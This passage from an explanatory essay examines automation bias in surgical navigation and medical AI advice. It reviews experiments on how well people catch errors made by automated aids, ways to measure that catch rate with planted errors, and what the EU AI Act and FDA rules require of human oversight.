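The surgeon is more likely to take such a disagreement seriously after seeing the machine fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students used the Berlin group's simulated life-support system, with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults.

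The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it failed to announce two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure the students knew about both. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

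| | Warned only | Warned, and saw two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute in quiet periods | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the next fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

People who had seen the aid miss faults during training were much more likely to catch later faults that it missed, while a warning alone left most people vulnerable to missing them. But the same training did not make people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

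People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. For navigation, that would mean practising separately with a reference marker that has been knocked out of place, a match to the wrong vertebra, a wrongly drawn tool and a brain that has shifted. A trainee who has only seen a crosshair jump off the patient may not be ready for one that has drifted by 4 mm.

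It is less clear how long the protection lasts. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports on the same 88 students whose checking Manzey and colleagues analysed. Nine (20%) of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had seen it give one wrong diagnosis at the start.

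| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 accepted it | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 accepted it | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the wrong one. After 20 correct diagnoses, the earlier failure made almost no difference. The groups are too small to prove that the protection fades, and the students who had seen a failure kept checking more readings throughout. But the table only weakly supports the idea that seeing one failure protects people for long. Surgeons may go years between failures, so they would probably need regular practice.

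*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". They also suggest that experiencing failures reduces errors but a warning does not.

A recent trial doesn't prove that training fails, though it is easy to read that way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025, each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers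 had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm fell on the three cases with errors, raw scores in those cases would have fallen by about 23 points. The advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

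The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the unaltered advice improving scores. To test the training, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the same planted errors. The Berlin experiments suggest that a third group, which practised on the chatbot's mistakes, would be the most interesting.

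### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate, because the experimenter knows how many errors there were. In a test of surgical navigation on a model, the experimenter would secretly shift the registration by, say, 5 mm in some sessions but not others. The catch rate is the share of shifted sessions in which the surgeon stops, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the unshifted sessions.

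A small test with planted errors is weak evidence that a surgeon rarely misses them, even if the surgeon catches every one. By the same rule of thumb used for clean operations, a surgeon who catches all n planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n.

| Planted errors | Missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
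| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Comparing two kinds of training also takes more people than most studies have had. If each person faces one planted error, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

Giving each person many errors looks like a cheap way round this, but it doesn't work as well as it seems. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each received 12 wrong suggestions, which makes 324 in all. But one radiologist's answers tend to resemble one another. If m is the number of errors per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers, the effective number of answers is

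$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, the 324 answers carry about as much information as 101 answers from different people.

A more serious problem is that planted errors change the people being tested. In Bahner's warned-only group, 80% of students overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, but only 22% overlooked the next one. The average of about 51% doesn't describe the students either before or after that first surprise. If a surgeon hasn't seen a bad registration for years, only the first planted error tests how well they normally check. A bound of 1% on that miss rate would therefore take about 300 surgeons, each tested once, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

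Frequent errors also make people more alert. Errors were far more common in Condino's experiment and the mammogram experiment than they are in practice, so people probably catch a larger share of errors in tests like these than they would if one registration in 500 were bad.

Airports avoid this problem by testing screeners during their ordinary work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Missing one does no harm because the weapon isn't really in the bag, whereas a surgeon who misses a shift planted in the guidance could drill in the wrong place.

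Simulation on plastic models or cadavers is the obvious place to start testing surgeons with planted errors. Its weakness is that surgeons know they are being tested and that no patient will be harmed. A hospital could get closer to real conditions by planting the error only during the landmark check, before anyone cuts or drills. The software would show a shifted image, wait for the surgeon to accept or reject it, and then restore the correct one.

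This would still carry risks. The software might fail to restore the picture, so a second person would have to confirm that it had. Surgeons might also come to treat a real error as another test. The hospital could guard against that by having surgeons re-register whenever they reject the picture, whether the error is real or planted. Nobody seems to have tried this in an operating room, and an ethics committee would reasonably want good results from simulation first.

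### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were not due to apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027, and the Act does not cover navigation software without AI.

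Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure the actual rate. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if makers meet it with a warning in the manual. In Bahner's study, four out of five students who were only warned that the aid could fail overlooked the first fault it missed.

US rules concentrate on the device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a committee of the surgeons' society SAGES, explains the FDA's three main routes to market. Most devices go through 510(k) clearance, where the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device, and premarket approval is for high-risk devices. Proprio's Paradigm, an AI guidance system for spine surgery,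 was cleared through 510(k).

According to Guzman and colleagues, current rules have no standard measure of how well a system registers images to the patient. Without one, regulators can hardly set a standard for the share of registration errors that surgeons should catch. The white paper argues that surgical guidance needs stricter treatment than diagnostic software because surgeons have no time to cross-check it before acting. That claim about time is too strong for navigation, where a surgeon can usually stop for two minutes before drilling. For systems that guide surgeons in real time, the paper proposes clinical studies, tests with users and continued tracking of users' competence. Makers and hospitals could plant errors in any of these to measure the share that surgeons catch, without needing a new kind of study.

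The FDA already expects makers of many devices to test them with users. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, it recommends at least 15 participants from each main user group and asks makers to look for the causes of mistakes, not to estimate how often they happen. That is often enough people to reveal a confusing button, but if all 15 caught a planted registration error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.
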